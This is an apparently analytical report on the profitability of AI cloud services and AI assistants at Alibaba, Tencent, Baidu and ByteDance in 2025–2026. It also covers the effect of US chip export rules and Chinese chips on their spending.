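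In the March quarter, reported profit rose 21%, about twice as fast as adjusted profit. The increase looked larger because a one-off share-based payment of RMB 4.0bn at an overseas subsidiary had lowered reported profit a year earlier.

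## Whether AI cloud services are profitable

Alibaba's cloud division had an adjusted EBITA margin of 14.5% in the September quarter of 2026, up from 9.0% in the December quarter of 2025. Tencent's cloud business made a profit in 2025, and Baidu does not publish profit figures for its cloud business. It is less certain that the AI services within these businesses earn a good return. A hardware shortage probably explains some of the increase in Alibaba's margin, and the cost of the servers it bought in 2026 has only begun to reduce its profit.

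### What a cloud company sells

A cloud company buys servers and charges other companies to use them. In the simplest arrangement, a customer rents chips for a time and runs its own software on them. A customer can also pay by the token to use a model that the cloud company runs. Or it can buy finished software, such as a program that writes up meetings, at a price that covers the cost of the model it uses.

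Tencent's managers told analysts in March 2026 that renting out bare chips brought the lowest prices and margins, selling tokens earned more, and platforms and finished software earned the most. According to Dolphin Research, the managers said that moving from chips towards software had made Tencent Cloud profitable.

One would expect that order. A customer renting a chip can compare prices for the same chip elsewhere, or buy one. When customers pay for tokens instead, the cloud company chooses the chip and can serve many of them from one machine, but it takes on the risk that the machine stands idle.

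### Alibaba Cloud's margin in the December quarter

Alibaba Cloud's revenue grew by 36%, from RMB 31.7bn to RMB 43.3bn, but its adjusted EBITA grew by only 25%, from RMB 3.1bn to RMB 3.9bn. The margin fell from 9.9% to 9.0%. The RMB 0.8bn increase in adjusted EBITA was about 7% of the RMB 11.5bn increase in revenue.

AI services may be less profitable than older ones such as storage and databases, but the accounts don't prove it. AI products brought in RMB 12.4bn two quarters later, so unless their revenue fell in between, they made up at most 29% of the division's revenue in the December quarter. The rest came from ordinary services, whose prices and costs may also have changed. Alibaba said that spending on winning customers and on new technology held back the division's profit. The division would have earned RMB 0.4bn more at the previous year's margin, and somewhat higher sales spending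 could account for the difference.

### The growth of AI products

Alibaba reported that its revenue from AI products had at least doubled year on year for ten quarters in a row. This doesn't show whether the products are profitable, and without a base figure it shows little about the size of the business. Growth at that rate multiplies revenue by at least eight over three years. The claim would be true of a business that grew from RMB 0.1bn a quarter to RMB 0.8bn, or 2% of the division's revenue, and of one that grew from RMB 1bn to RMB 8bn, or 18%.

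In its June-quarter results, Alibaba put revenue from AI products at RMB 12.4bn, or 26% of the cloud division's RMB 48.4bn. AI revenue had been at most RMB 6.2bn a year earlier, so AI products contributed at least 41% of the division's growth. In the September quarter they brought in RMB 17.9bn, or 29% of the division's revenue.

Revenue from the rest of the division rose by 19% between the June and September quarters, which is fast for ordinary cloud services. Higher prices probably helped, and AI agents may have contributed. Tencent's managers explained that an agent that writes and runs software does much of its work on ordinary processors and memory. AI can therefore create demand for products that Alibaba does not label as AI, so the published figure may understate AI's effect on revenue.

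### The price rises of March 2026

Chinese cloud companies had long had thin margins because customers who disliked their prices could buy their own servers. The companies gained bargaining power in March 2026. Several raised prices in the 24 hours before Tencent's results call on 18 March, with increases of up to 34% at Alibaba Cloud.

Tencent's managers blamed a shortage of processors, memory and drives. They said manufacturers had sold these months or years ahead and were supplying the largest cloud companies first, so smaller providers and ordinary businesses could no longer count on buying their own. Demand was recovering at the same time, and the managers said margins were so low that cloud companies had little choice but to pass on higher costs.

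Passing higher costs on to customers does not improve a cloud company's margin. If a service costs RMB 90 and sells for RMB 100, and both figures rise by RMB 10, the profit is still RMB 10 and the margin drops from 10% to 9.1%. But the company can also charge more for servers it bought before the shortage, and the depreciation on those servers stays the same. Until it replaces them, most of the price increase on those servers is profit.

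### Alibaba Cloud in 2026

Alibaba Cloud's margin improved after the price rises, as the table shows (in RMB billion, with changes from a year earlier). The September figures come from the Tencent News article *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Adjusted EBITA | Margin | Margin a year earlier | Extra profit as a share of extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 43.3 (up 36%) | 3.9 (up 25%) | 9.0% | 9.9% | 7% |
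| June 2026 | 48.4 (up 45%) | 5.6 (up 133%) | 11.6% | 7.2% | 21% |
| September 2026 | 61.0 (up 53%) | 8.8 (up 121%) | 14.5% | 10.0% | 23% |

The June and September rows include the chip designer T-Head in both years, so they are not strictly comparable with the December row.

In the December quarter, the margin on new revenue was lower than the division's existing margin. By September, it was more than twice the existing margin. Eddie Wu had predicted in August that growth would speed up and profitability would keep improving as Alibaba added capacity (Chan, 2026, *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows*). Both happened in the next quarter.

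Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose by 64%, faster than the division's total, so the growth did not come only from selling computing power to itself. It did not depend on one-off hardware sales either, since recurring revenue from outside customers, which excludes computing equipment, grew by 67%, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. Demand came from carmakers, robotics companies, banks and biotechnology firms as well as internet companies. Customers also paid more in advance for cloud services, according to 东方财富网, possibly because they expected capacity to run short.

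Higher prices alone could explain the better margin, however. If a business has a margin of 10%, an average price rise of 5.3% with no change in costs lifts the margin to 14.5%. Alibaba Cloud's largest price increases were several times that size. Its costs also rose, so higher prices are probably only part of the explanation. Alibaba credited "revenue growth and improving operating efficiency" both in the December quarter, when the margin fell, and in the June quarter, when it rose, so its own explanation does not help to separate the effect of price from that of efficiency.

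Alibaba may also have saved money by designing its own chips, since the price of a bought chip includes the designer's profit as well as the cost of design and manufacturing. More than 650 outside customers had used the Zhenwu chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, through Alibaba Cloud by August 2026. The saving may be modest for chips that run finished models. Tencent's managers said that China has many suppliers of such chips and that these suppliers earn much lower margins than the makers of training chips.

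Rising depreciation could reduce the new margin. Alibaba's capital expenditure was RMB 118bn in the June and September quarters combined. If Alibaba spent all of it on servers with a five-year life, depreciation would rise by RMB 5.9bn a quarter, two thirds of the cloud division's adjusted EBITA in the September quarter. With a three-year life, it would rise by RMB 9.8bn, more than the division earned. The servers will also bring in revenue, but the September results included a full quarter's depreciation on only some of them.

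The return on earlier spending was positive but hard to measure. Alibaba invested about RMB 120bn in AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025. A year later, the cloud division was earning RMB 4.8bn more per quarter, or RMB 19bn a year. If the RMB 120bn produced all of that gain, the return was 16% a year before tax. But Alibaba kept buying machines, and some of the newer ones were already in use. Capital expenditure of all kinds in the December, June and September quarters totalled another RMB 147bn. Including that spending lowers the return to 7%.

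Neither percentage includes the cost of developing the Qwen models, which Alibaba records in AI Labs and Applications. That division's loss grew by RMB 7.1bn, from RMB 3.4bn to RMB 10.5bn, between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026. The increase was larger than the cloud division's gain, although part of it came from running a free assistant that is not an Alibaba Cloud product.

### Tencent and Baidu

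Tencent Cloud as a whole made an adjusted operating profit of RMB 5bn in 2025. Tencent combines cloud with payments in its accounts, so outsiders cannot calculate a cloud margin or see whether it improved in 2026.

Growth in Tencent's revenue from business services, which include cloud and the fees that merchants pay in Weixin's shops, sped up to 22% in the December quarter. Tencent's managers said that a shortage of memory and processors had let the company charge more for cloud services, and that short-video platforms and AI video tools needed more video processing. Cloud revenue alone rose by 35% in the September quarter of 2026, according to a commentary in the newspaper Securities Daily. Alibaba's growth may be faster partly because Tencent gives its own models and new AI products priority in the use of its chips.

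Baidu's AI cloud grew faster still, from a much smaller base. Its infrastructure revenue rose by 94% in the September quarter, to RMB 8.2bn, and revenue from renting out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, rose by 191%. But all of the growth in infrastructure revenue had happened by March. ChinaTechNews' *Baidu Highlights Massive AI Growth in Latest Financial Report* (2026) gives infrastructure revenue of RMB 16.1bn for the first half of 2026. About RMB 7.4bn of that came in the June quarter, which leaves about RMB 8.7bn for the March quarter, so revenue in the September quarter was about 6% lower than six months earlier. Large contracts that start or end in a particular quarter could cause such swings.

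GPU rental is also growing fast, but Tencent's managers ranked it lowest for margins. If Baidu's search advertising has a gross margin of 70%, the extra cloud revenue it gained in the year to September 2026 had a gross margin of only about 15%, before paying for sales staff and research. Alibaba Cloud kept 23% of its extra revenue after such costs. The Baidu estimate is rough, but it suggests that the same demand for AI computing can be much less profitable for one company than for another.

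### Token prices and the cost of running models

A company that sells tokens needs a price above the cost of producing them, and that cost depends on how busy its servers are:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the server ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

Suppose a server costs RMB 100 an hour, including depreciation and electricity, and produces 50 million tokens an hour at full use. A million tokens then cost the company RMB 2. If customers use only half the server's capacity, a million tokens cost RMB 4. At a price of RMB 3 per million tokens, the company earns RMB 1 per million at full use and loses RMB 1 per million at half use.

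Better chips and software lower the cost per token by producing more tokens per hour. Competitors can make the same improvements and cut their prices. If price and cost both halve, the percentage margin stays the same, but the company has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same profit.

The companies have told investors far more about token volumes than about token prices, so the evidence on prices in 2026 is indirect. Scarce hardware should help keep prices up. But in August Alibaba published the weights of its Qwen3.8-Max model, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a competitor with enough servers could run the same model and charge less for it if the licence allows. Alibaba Cloud led China's AI cloud market in 2025 with a share of 38.1%, according to the research firm Omdia, so many customers use other suppliers, which might offer the model for less. Tencent's managers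 also expect people to choose among models by price and performance, with no single winner.

Information on costs is just as incomplete. Alibaba paid more for a broad range of chip components in the June quarter, and a more expensive server raises the cost of every token it produces. Alibaba also linked the larger loss at its AI labs to the higher cost of running models for the Qwen app, but that cost can grow because people use the app more, even while each answer becomes cheaper. In March, Tencent's managers ranked cheaper operation third among their priorities, after training the best possible model and building good products.

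The Securities Daily commentary warned that price competition could reduce what cloud companies earn per unit while depreciation, energy and maintenance costs continue. That had not happened to Alibaba Cloud as a whole by September 2026, but its results came from a period when computing capacity was short and competitors had little to spare for undercutting its prices.

### How long AI chips stay useful

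饶 reported that Wu expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years. The return depends on how long the chips keep producing income after that. A company that spent RMB 90bn on servers and collected RMB 30bn at the end of each year, after running costs, would recover its money in three years but make no profit if the servers were then worthless. A fourth year at the same income would bring the return to about 13% a year, and a fifth to about 20%. Alibaba depreciates computer equipment over three to five years, so in this example its own accounting estimates would imply an annual return of anywhere from zero to about 20%.

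Baidu wrote down inefficient equipment, whereas Martin Lau said Tencent could resell computing capacity at a profit. But Lau was describing capacity that Tencent had ordered only a few months before, during a shortage. Baidu's write-down is better evidence about ageing chips, though the company did not publish the equipment's age or say how much of the write-down fell on AI servers.

New chip models also come out in quick succession. Alibaba Cloud began offering large groups of linked Zhenwu M890 chips in August 2026. In September, T-Head presented the next chip, the V900, which it plans to release commercially in the first quarter of 2027. An older chip keeps working when a better one appears, but its owner may have to rent it out for less. A long shortage, or export controls that make replacements harder to buy, would keep old chips valuable for longer.

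### The target of US$100bn a year

The growth needed to reach Wu's five-year target of US$100bn a year from outside customers depends on the starting point:

annual growth = (target ÷ starting revenue)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

Morningstar put the target at RMB 690bn and the growth at more than 40% a year, which implies starting revenue of less than RMB 128bn. Four times the cloud division's December-quarter revenue is RMB 173bn, and reaching the target from that level would require growth of only 32% a year. However, RMB 173bn is too high a starting point because it includes sales to other parts of Alibaba.

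In the September quarter, outside customers paid the cloud division about RMB 47bn, equivalent to RMB 188bn a year. The yuan had also risen against the dollar, so US$100bn was worth about RMB 670bn. Wu said in November that he was keeping the target for 2030. Reaching it would take growth of about 37% a year for four years, or 34% if the revenue of AI Labs and Applications also counts and all of it comes from outside customers.

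Alibaba Cloud was growing much faster than that, but Wu expects cloud revenue to grow by only 30% to 45% in the next year. He attributed the slowdown to new chip export controls, which the US government announced on 16 November, according to 凤凰网. If outside revenue grows by 30% in the first year, it will have to grow by 40% in each of the next three years.

Wu also aims for a margin of 20% by 2030, several years earlier than Morningstar forecast. On revenue of RMB 670bn, that would produce a profit of RMB 134bn a year. At the September quarter's rate, Alibaba Cloud earns RMB 35bn a year. Even if its margin stayed at that quarter's 14.5%, profit could almost triple to RMB 97bn, provided that prices hold once chips become easier to buy. If prices fell by 5% and costs stayed the same, annual profit would be RMB 34bn lower, a reduction nearly as large as the division's current profit.

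## Whether free AI assistants will earn money

Alibaba and Tencent still spent far more on AI models and assistants in the September quarter of 2026 than they earned from them. Most people use the assistants without paying. Tools for office work seem the most likely source of income, but the evidence so far is mostly about how many people use them, with little about how much those people pay.

### Why companies pay to win free users

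Someone who looks for shoes on Taobao sees the sellers that paid Alibaba for a prominent position. If they ask an AI assistant instead, the assistant's owner controls which sellers appear and can charge them for the placement. Shopping and search companies therefore risk losing income when people go to another company's assistant first. Baidu's app lost 15% of its monthly users in a year, many of them probably to assistants.

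A free assistant can be worth its cost to Alibaba without earning anything itself if it stops rival assistants from diverting Alibaba's existing revenue. Merchants paid Alibaba RMB 102.7bn for advertising and other services in the December quarter, so losing 1% of that would reduce its revenue by about RMB 1bn a quarter. Outsiders can't check this benefit in the accounts, because companies don't separately report revenue they would otherwise have lost.

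The companies also hope for new income from advertising, commissions on purchases and fees for work tools.

It is uncertain how much a company gains from owning the AI assistant that people open first. According to Dolphin Research, Tencent's managers told analysts in March that chatbots had once seemed the only gateway to AI, but that agents would let many companies build their own gateways. If they are right, a large chatbot audience is less valuable than it looked. Tencent had a reason to prefer this view, since its own assistant, Yuanbao, was well behind ByteDance's Doubao.

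### The Lunar New Year campaigns

Lunar New Year fell on 17 February 2026, and the companies used the custom of giving money in red envelopes to promote their assistants. Tencent spent RMB 1bn on Yuanbao, as Mo and Kim (2026) reported for Reuters. Alibaba announced a budget of RMB 3bn for Qwen, and Baidu announced RMB 500m for its ERNIE Assistant. ByteDance promoted Doubao on the state broadcaster's New Year gala. These promotions came after the December quarter, so they can't have contributed to that quarter's falls in profit.

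On 13 February the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces China's competition law, summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin and several other companies. It told them to obey competition and pricing laws in their promotions and to avoid "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that everyone loses. The warning applied to promotions in general, not only those for AI apps.

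Many of the new users soon left. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), an analysis for the newspaper 新京报 with data from the research firm Xsignal, puts Qwen's monthly users at 72m in January and 322m in February. The number then fell to between 170m and 190m before recovering to just over 200m in June. The net gain since January was about 130m, roughly half of February's increase, although some of the June users may have arrived after the campaign. Alibaba's announced budget comes to about RMB 23 for each user in that net gain.

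Yuanbao did worse, with monthly users falling almost 40% from the February peak to 79m in June. Tencent's campaign cost about RMB 13 for each of those 79m users, and more for each new user it kept, because some of them already used Yuanbao. Doubao gained nearly 200m users between January and June and had around 500m or more from March onwards.

### How many people use each assistant

Research firms count users differently. Xsignal's figure for Doubao combines the app and the website, whereas the QuestMobile figures in 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) cover only apps. 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026) reports that QuestMobile also measured how often people used each assistant in September.

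| Assistant (owner) | Monthly users, June 2026 (Xsignal) | Monthly app users, first half of 2026 (QuestMobile) | Uses per person, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 528m | 382m | 72.0 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | just over 200m | 167m | under 20 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 165m | 130m | 65.9 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 79m | – | 38.7 |
| ERNIE Assistant (Baidu) | 10m to 100m | – | under 20 |

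The companies' own user counts are also hard to compare. Alibaba announced more than 300m monthly users for Qwen in February "across all platforms", which may include people who never opened the phone app. Tencent counted 114m for Yuanbao at the end of its campaign, while Xsignal's figures imply a February peak of about 130m. Baidu's assistant users are the hardest to count because its search engine also gives AI answers, and including everyone who saw one would bring its total to several hundred million.

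Doubao has the most users on every count, with 419m by September according to QuestMobile. Its lead in usage is even larger. Those users opened Doubao 72 times each that month, or about 30bn times in total. Qwen's 167m app users opened it fewer than 20 times each, or at most 3.3bn times in total.

However, growth may be slowing among the leading assistants. Doubao's uses per person fell by 6.1% between June and September, according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026). QuestMobile concluded that the contest to sign up users was nearly over and that companies now had to get people to use their assistants more often.

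### Shopping through Qwen

On 15 January 2026 Alibaba connected Qwen to its shopping, food delivery, map, travel and payment services. Users could then ask for a coffee or a train ticket and have the app order it. By the end of February about 140m people had made their first purchase this way. These purchases included food, groceries, tickets and travel bookings as well as goods from Taobao.

Subsidies inflated that number. The campaign budget works out at about RMB 21 per first-time buyer, roughly the price of a milk tea, which was one of the things Alibaba gave away. Accepting a free drink shows that a person can order through an assistant, but it is weak evidence that they would pay full price. The figure also covers only first purchases, so it doesn't show how many people bought again.

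Later evidence is indirect. Qwen lost well over 100m monthly users after the campaign ended, and those who remained used it less than once a day on average. According to 程 (2026), in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期*, by November the app could help with tasks in more than 20 areas, including shopping, travel and study. This doesn't show how much people buy through it. Low use is less of a problem for shopping than for advertising, because someone who orders lunch through Qwen once a week may be worth more to Alibaba than someone who chats with it every day.

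But Alibaba gains only from purchases that people wouldn't otherwise have made in its other apps. Taobao had 983m monthly users in the first half of 2026, so most people who shop through Qwen probably already used Taobao. Suppose each of Qwen's 200m users placed one extra order of RMB 50 a month and Alibaba kept 5% of the price. That would bring in RMB 1.5bn a quarter, compared with the RMB 10.5bn that AI Labs and Applications lost in the September quarter.

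The division's revenue was RMB 4.4bn in that quarter, above the RMB 3.5bn forecast in the newspaper 证券时报. Its costs were therefore about RMB 15bn. Revenue was up RMB 1.5bn (51%) from a year earlier, while costs were up about RMB 8.6bn. The revenue covers models and work tools as well as the Qwen app, so the app's own revenue must be lower.

### Advertising and subscriptions

An assistant usually gives one answer where a search page lists many links, which leaves less room for advertisements. Users may also distrust an answer that an advertiser paid for. Baidu has more experience with this problem than Alibaba or Tencent, and its revenue from AI-native marketing fell by 15% in the year to September 2026, according to 中国商报.

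Baidu's older advertising business gives a rough idea of what an assistant could earn. In the September quarter Baidu took in about RMB 20 of online marketing revenue per monthly user of its app. If Alibaba took in the same from each of 200m Qwen users, it would make about RMB 4bn in revenue a quarter. This estimate is generous, because people who use a search engine are often looking for something to buy, and some of Baidu's advertising revenue comes from outside the app.

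Tencent's managers pointed out in March that consumer subscriptions and expensive coding agents are less common in China than in the United States. But people in China do pay for online services. Tencent had 253m paid subscriptions in September 2026, according to its results announcement, although that was 5% fewer than a year earlier. A music or video service can require a subscription for songs and series that people can't easily get elsewhere, while a company that charges for a chatbot has to compete with free ones that do most of the same things.

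If 5% of Qwen's 200m users paid RMB 30 a month, Alibaba would collect RMB 0.9bn a quarter. Adding this to the hypothetical figures for shopping and advertising gives RMB 6.4bn, about 60% of the AI division's loss, before subtracting any extra cost of serving those users. Alibaba's cloud customers also pay to use the Qwen models that the division develops, so the app does not have to cover the whole loss.

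### Assistants for work

AI work assistants had 193m monthly users in October 2026, up 84% from July, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Across phones and computers, Alibaba's QwenWork had 46.7m users, Tencent's WorkBuddy had 36.7m and ByteDance's Doubao Work had 19.3m. Tencent had launched WorkBuddy in March.

Tencent reported more than 10m daily users for WorkBuddy in November, and total use of over 100 trillion tokens a day. That is about 10m tokens per user, far more than anyone could read. An agent working through a long task repeatedly processes files and its own earlier steps, using tokens each time. Tencent believes WorkBuddy is the largest AI application in China by token use. ByteDance reported 180 trillion tokens a day in June, but that covered all use of its Doubao models.

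High token use is a sign that people give WorkBuddy real work, and it is also a cost. The cost depends on what Tencent spends to process a million tokens, which the following example assumes:

| Assumed cost per million tokens | Cost per month | Cost per monthly user | Monthly fee needed if 5% of users pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB 0.10 | RMB 0.3bn | RMB 8 | about RMB 160 |
| RMB 1.00 | RMB 3bn | RMB 82 | about RMB 1,600 |

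A company might pay RMB 160 a month for a tool that saves an employee a few hours, but RMB 1,600 would be hard to charge in a market where Tencent says expensive coding agents are rare. Models that are cheaper to run would help, and Tencent says its new Hy4 flash model significantly lowers the cost of producing answers.

Tencent said WorkBuddy helped its cloud revenue grow faster in the September quarter. But Tencent also gave more computing power to model services and chip rental, so WorkBuddy's earnings can't be worked out from the 35% rise in cloud revenue. Selling and marketing expenses rose by RMB 0.7bn from a year earlier, mainly because Tencent was promoting WorkBuddy and similar products. 韦 (2026) reported in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* that Tencent also made large advance payments for computing power, partly to run WorkBuddy.

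Alibaba has a clearer example of paying customers in Accio, its AI tool for companies that trade across borders. Accio had 100,000 paying companies in the September quarter, twice as many as in the quarter before, according to 程. This is evidence that businesses will pay, but even if each paid RMB 1,000 a month, the total would be only RMB 0.3bn a quarter.

### Competition and the price of an assistant

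Fewer competitors and scarce computing power are reasons to expect free AI assistants to earn money later. ByteDance and Alibaba had 74% of the combined monthly users of China's 13 largest AI apps in June, by 杜 and 罗's count, and Yuanbao's decline suggests that even a rich company can fall behind. Companies that survive the competition can stop paying to attract users and start charging some of those they already have. A shortage of computing power gives them another reason to charge. In July the developer of the Kimi assistant restricted some free services so that paying customers would have enough capacity. Companies also don't need most users to pay if a minority pays for agents to do enough work.

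Some evidence from outside China supports this. 虎嗅's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), an August commentary, attributed most of the year's growth in AI revenue worldwide to agents for coding and other work. It noted that this growth seemed to slow in July, and that observers disagreed over whether coding tools were near their peak or office tools were only beginning. The later rise in users of Chinese office assistants favours the second view, but it isn't yet evidence about revenue.

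The opposing argument is that people switch assistants easily. Qwen lost more than 40% of its monthly users as soon as the gifts stopped. Many people also use several assistants. QuestMobile's user counts for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek add up to 679m, but it put the total number of people using such apps at 499m in May (TechNode's *QuestMobile*, 2026) and 546m in the third quarter (김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 AI 시장, 실행력 중심으로 전환…AI 네이티브 앱 이용자 5억4600만명*). If one assistant starts charging, these people can switch to another they already have.

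Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can also afford to keep their assistants free, because each has another business to protect. If one of them charged for ordinary questions, the others would have good reason to keep theirs free. Phone makers can likewise offer the assistants built into their devices without a separate fee.

Assistants for everyday questions will probably stay free, because users can switch easily and none of the companies that own them needs the fees to survive. Companies have a better chance of charging for work assistants, because an employer can compare the price with the wages it saves, and moving a team's files and routines to another product takes effort. But Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu compete for this market too, and they may give work assistants away for as long as they think the users are worth having.

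## Whether the companies can get the chips

The companies' AI spending depended on chip supply as well as money, because they could not always buy the advanced chips they wanted. The shortage held down Tencent's spending in 2025 and pushed part of it into later years. By November 2026 Tencent's managers thought Chinese chips were good enough to run finished models, but they expected new US export rules to slow the training of new ones.

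### Tencent's spending shortfall in 2025

Tencent's capital expenditure was RMB 79.2bn in 2025, only about 3% more than in 2024. Martin Lau told reporters in March that the company had expected to spend more but had trouble getting advanced AI chips, according to Mo and Kim. In the December quarter, Tencent spent RMB 16.9bn on what it calls operating capital expenditure, mostly servers and similar equipment. That was 51% less than a year earlier, although an unusually high figure in late 2024 exaggerates the fall.

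Tencent's later spending supports Lau's account, although he had an interest in blaming suppliers and these numbers alone could suggest that the company was being careful with its money. Its capital expenditure in the September quarter of 2026 alone was RMB 81.4bn, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Higher prices explain part of that jump, so the computing power Tencent bought rose by less than its spending.

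The shortage made little difference to profit in the December quarter. If Tencent had spent another RMB 20bn earlier in 2025 on servers with a five-year life, depreciation would have been RMB 1bn higher in the quarter, and adjusted operating profit would have grown by 15% instead of 17%. The shortage also left Tencent with less computing power to rent out, which probably cost it some revenue.

Tencent's failure to get the machines it wanted mattered more for the forecasts investors were debating in March. It still wanted them, so that spending was still to come. Its managers told analysts they would add computing power faster in the second half of 2026, using rented capacity, high-end imported chips that had become available again, and a growing number of Chinese chips.

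### Export rules and Chinese purchase limits

The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, mainly because of their possible military use. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that the US allowed, partly to create demand for Chinese ones. The main changes in 2025 and 2026 were:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US required a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits |
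| July 2025 | The US agreed to license the H20 again; China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the chip's security |
| September 2025 | The same regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China |
| January 2026 | The US began to consider licences for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | The US restricted chip exports to five more countries and to data centres that serve Chinese companies |

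Tencent therefore had two governments to satisfy in 2025, and for much of the year at least one of them stood in the way.

The Federal Register (2026) sets out the January rule's conditions. A supplier's total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. If American customers move on to newer chips, the quota for the older one stops growing. The buyer must also screen its own customers, so that nobody without permission can use the chips remotely.

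Licensed chips can be expensive. When Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, he said the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia would have to raise its price by a third to keep the same income after paying that share.

A company that doesn't know how long a licence for imported chips will last has a reason to buy as many as it can while the licence is valid. Its cash flow then swings from quarter to quarter, but the effect on profit is smooth because the company depreciates the chips over time, as it does other server parts.

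### The restrictions of November 2026

A Chinese company could not avoid the earlier rules by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had required licences for such purchases since November 2023. It restated the requirement in guidance dated 31 May 2026 (BIS, 2026). But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chips for its own data centre and rent a Chinese customer access to them over the internet.

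The US government closed most of this gap with a rule that it announced on 16 November and put into force three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, describes two new licence requirements.

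One measure covers exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US. The US government believes these countries pose an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report.

The other applies anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which the US calculates for each chip as follows:

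total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 of these chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

This limit is a bigger obstacle to training models than to running them. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so they can't easily divide the work between separate small sites. A finished model can run at many small sites, each below the limit.

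Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Two days after the announcement, James Mitchell told analysts that Tencent was already leaving some contracts for computing power that it had paid for in advance. He expected some of the money to come back, according to 卫夕指北 (2026) in *小微日活3000万*. Cancelling a contract improves cash flow and removes a future expense, but leaves Tencent with less computing power for its next model.

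The rule could still change, as BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

### Renting and buying

Tencent prefers to buy computing equipment rather than rent it, because server owners add a markup to the rent. Its managers told analysts in March that shortages and regulations sometimes forced the company to rent, according to Dolphin Research.

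In a hypothetical example, a server costs RMB 1m and lasts five years. If Tencent buys it, depreciation is RMB 50,000 a quarter. If Tencent instead rents it from an owner that charges 30% more than that, it pays RMB 65,000 a quarter, or RMB 1.3m over five years. Renting lowers quarterly profit by RMB 15,000 more than buying does, but Tencent avoids paying RMB 1m at the start.

Renting can still be cheaper if chips go out of date quickly. In this example, total rent passes the purchase price only after about three years and ten months. A company that ends the contract before then pays less than a buyer, ignoring interest and any resale value. If the contract runs for five years, the company carries the same risk as an owner and also pays the markup.

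A shift towards renting chips also makes capital expenditure a poorer measure of AI spending. If two companies use the same number of chips, the one that rents them through ordinary service contracts will report lower capital expenditure and, because it pays the owner's markup, lower profit. Some of Tencent's AI costs in 2026 were probably rental fees of this kind, including part of the rise in its research expenses.

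### Chinese chips

A company that can't import or rent the chips it wants can buy Chinese ones. The price of a chip matters less than the price of the work it does:

relative cost of the work = relative price of the chip ÷ relative speed

If a Chinese chip costs half as much as an Nvidia chip and works at 40% of the speed, the chips for the same work cost 25% more. The company also needs two and a half times as many chips, which use more electricity and space, so a larger share of the total cost reduces profit immediately.

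Better software can narrow this gap without any change to the chip. Mitchell said in November that Chinese chips were producing far more tokens than he would have expected a year earlier, and that they could run an efficient model such as Hy4 flash well. According to 卫夕指北, Hy4 flash is 95% cheaper than the full Hy4 model. A slow chip is less of a handicap when each answer needs so much less computing.

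Tencent's managers said in March that they wanted to buy the best training chips on the market. They said designing their own was not a priority, because training chips are extremely hard to design and manufacture. Their plan depended on access to foreign technology, so the November rule hurts it more than it would hurt a plan based on Chinese chips.

### T-Head and Kunlunxin

Alibaba and Baidu save an outside designer's profit by having chip designers of their own, but they have to pay engineers before they have anything to install. Whether the saving is large enough depends on how many chips they use:

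break-even number of chips = cost of design ÷ (price of a bought chip − cost of making one)

Suppose a company can buy chips for RMB 100,000 each, or spend RMB 2bn designing its own and have them made for RMB 50,000 each. The two options cost the same at 40,000 chips, but designing its own reduces profit sooner. If the chips last five years, buying 40,000 reduces profit by RMB 0.8bn a year. Designing its own and having 40,000 made reduces profit by RMB 2.4bn in the first year, because most of the design cost is expensed immediately, and by RMB 0.4bn in each of the next four.

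Alibaba already uses T-Head chips for both kinds of work. It is training the next Qwen model on them, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), and Model Studio runs models for customers on Chinese chips. Alibaba planned to have the Zhenwu M890 in full use by the end of 2026. Accounts of the November results call differ on when it will mass-produce the J900, the chip planned after the V900. Global Times gives 2027, but the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 gives 2028.

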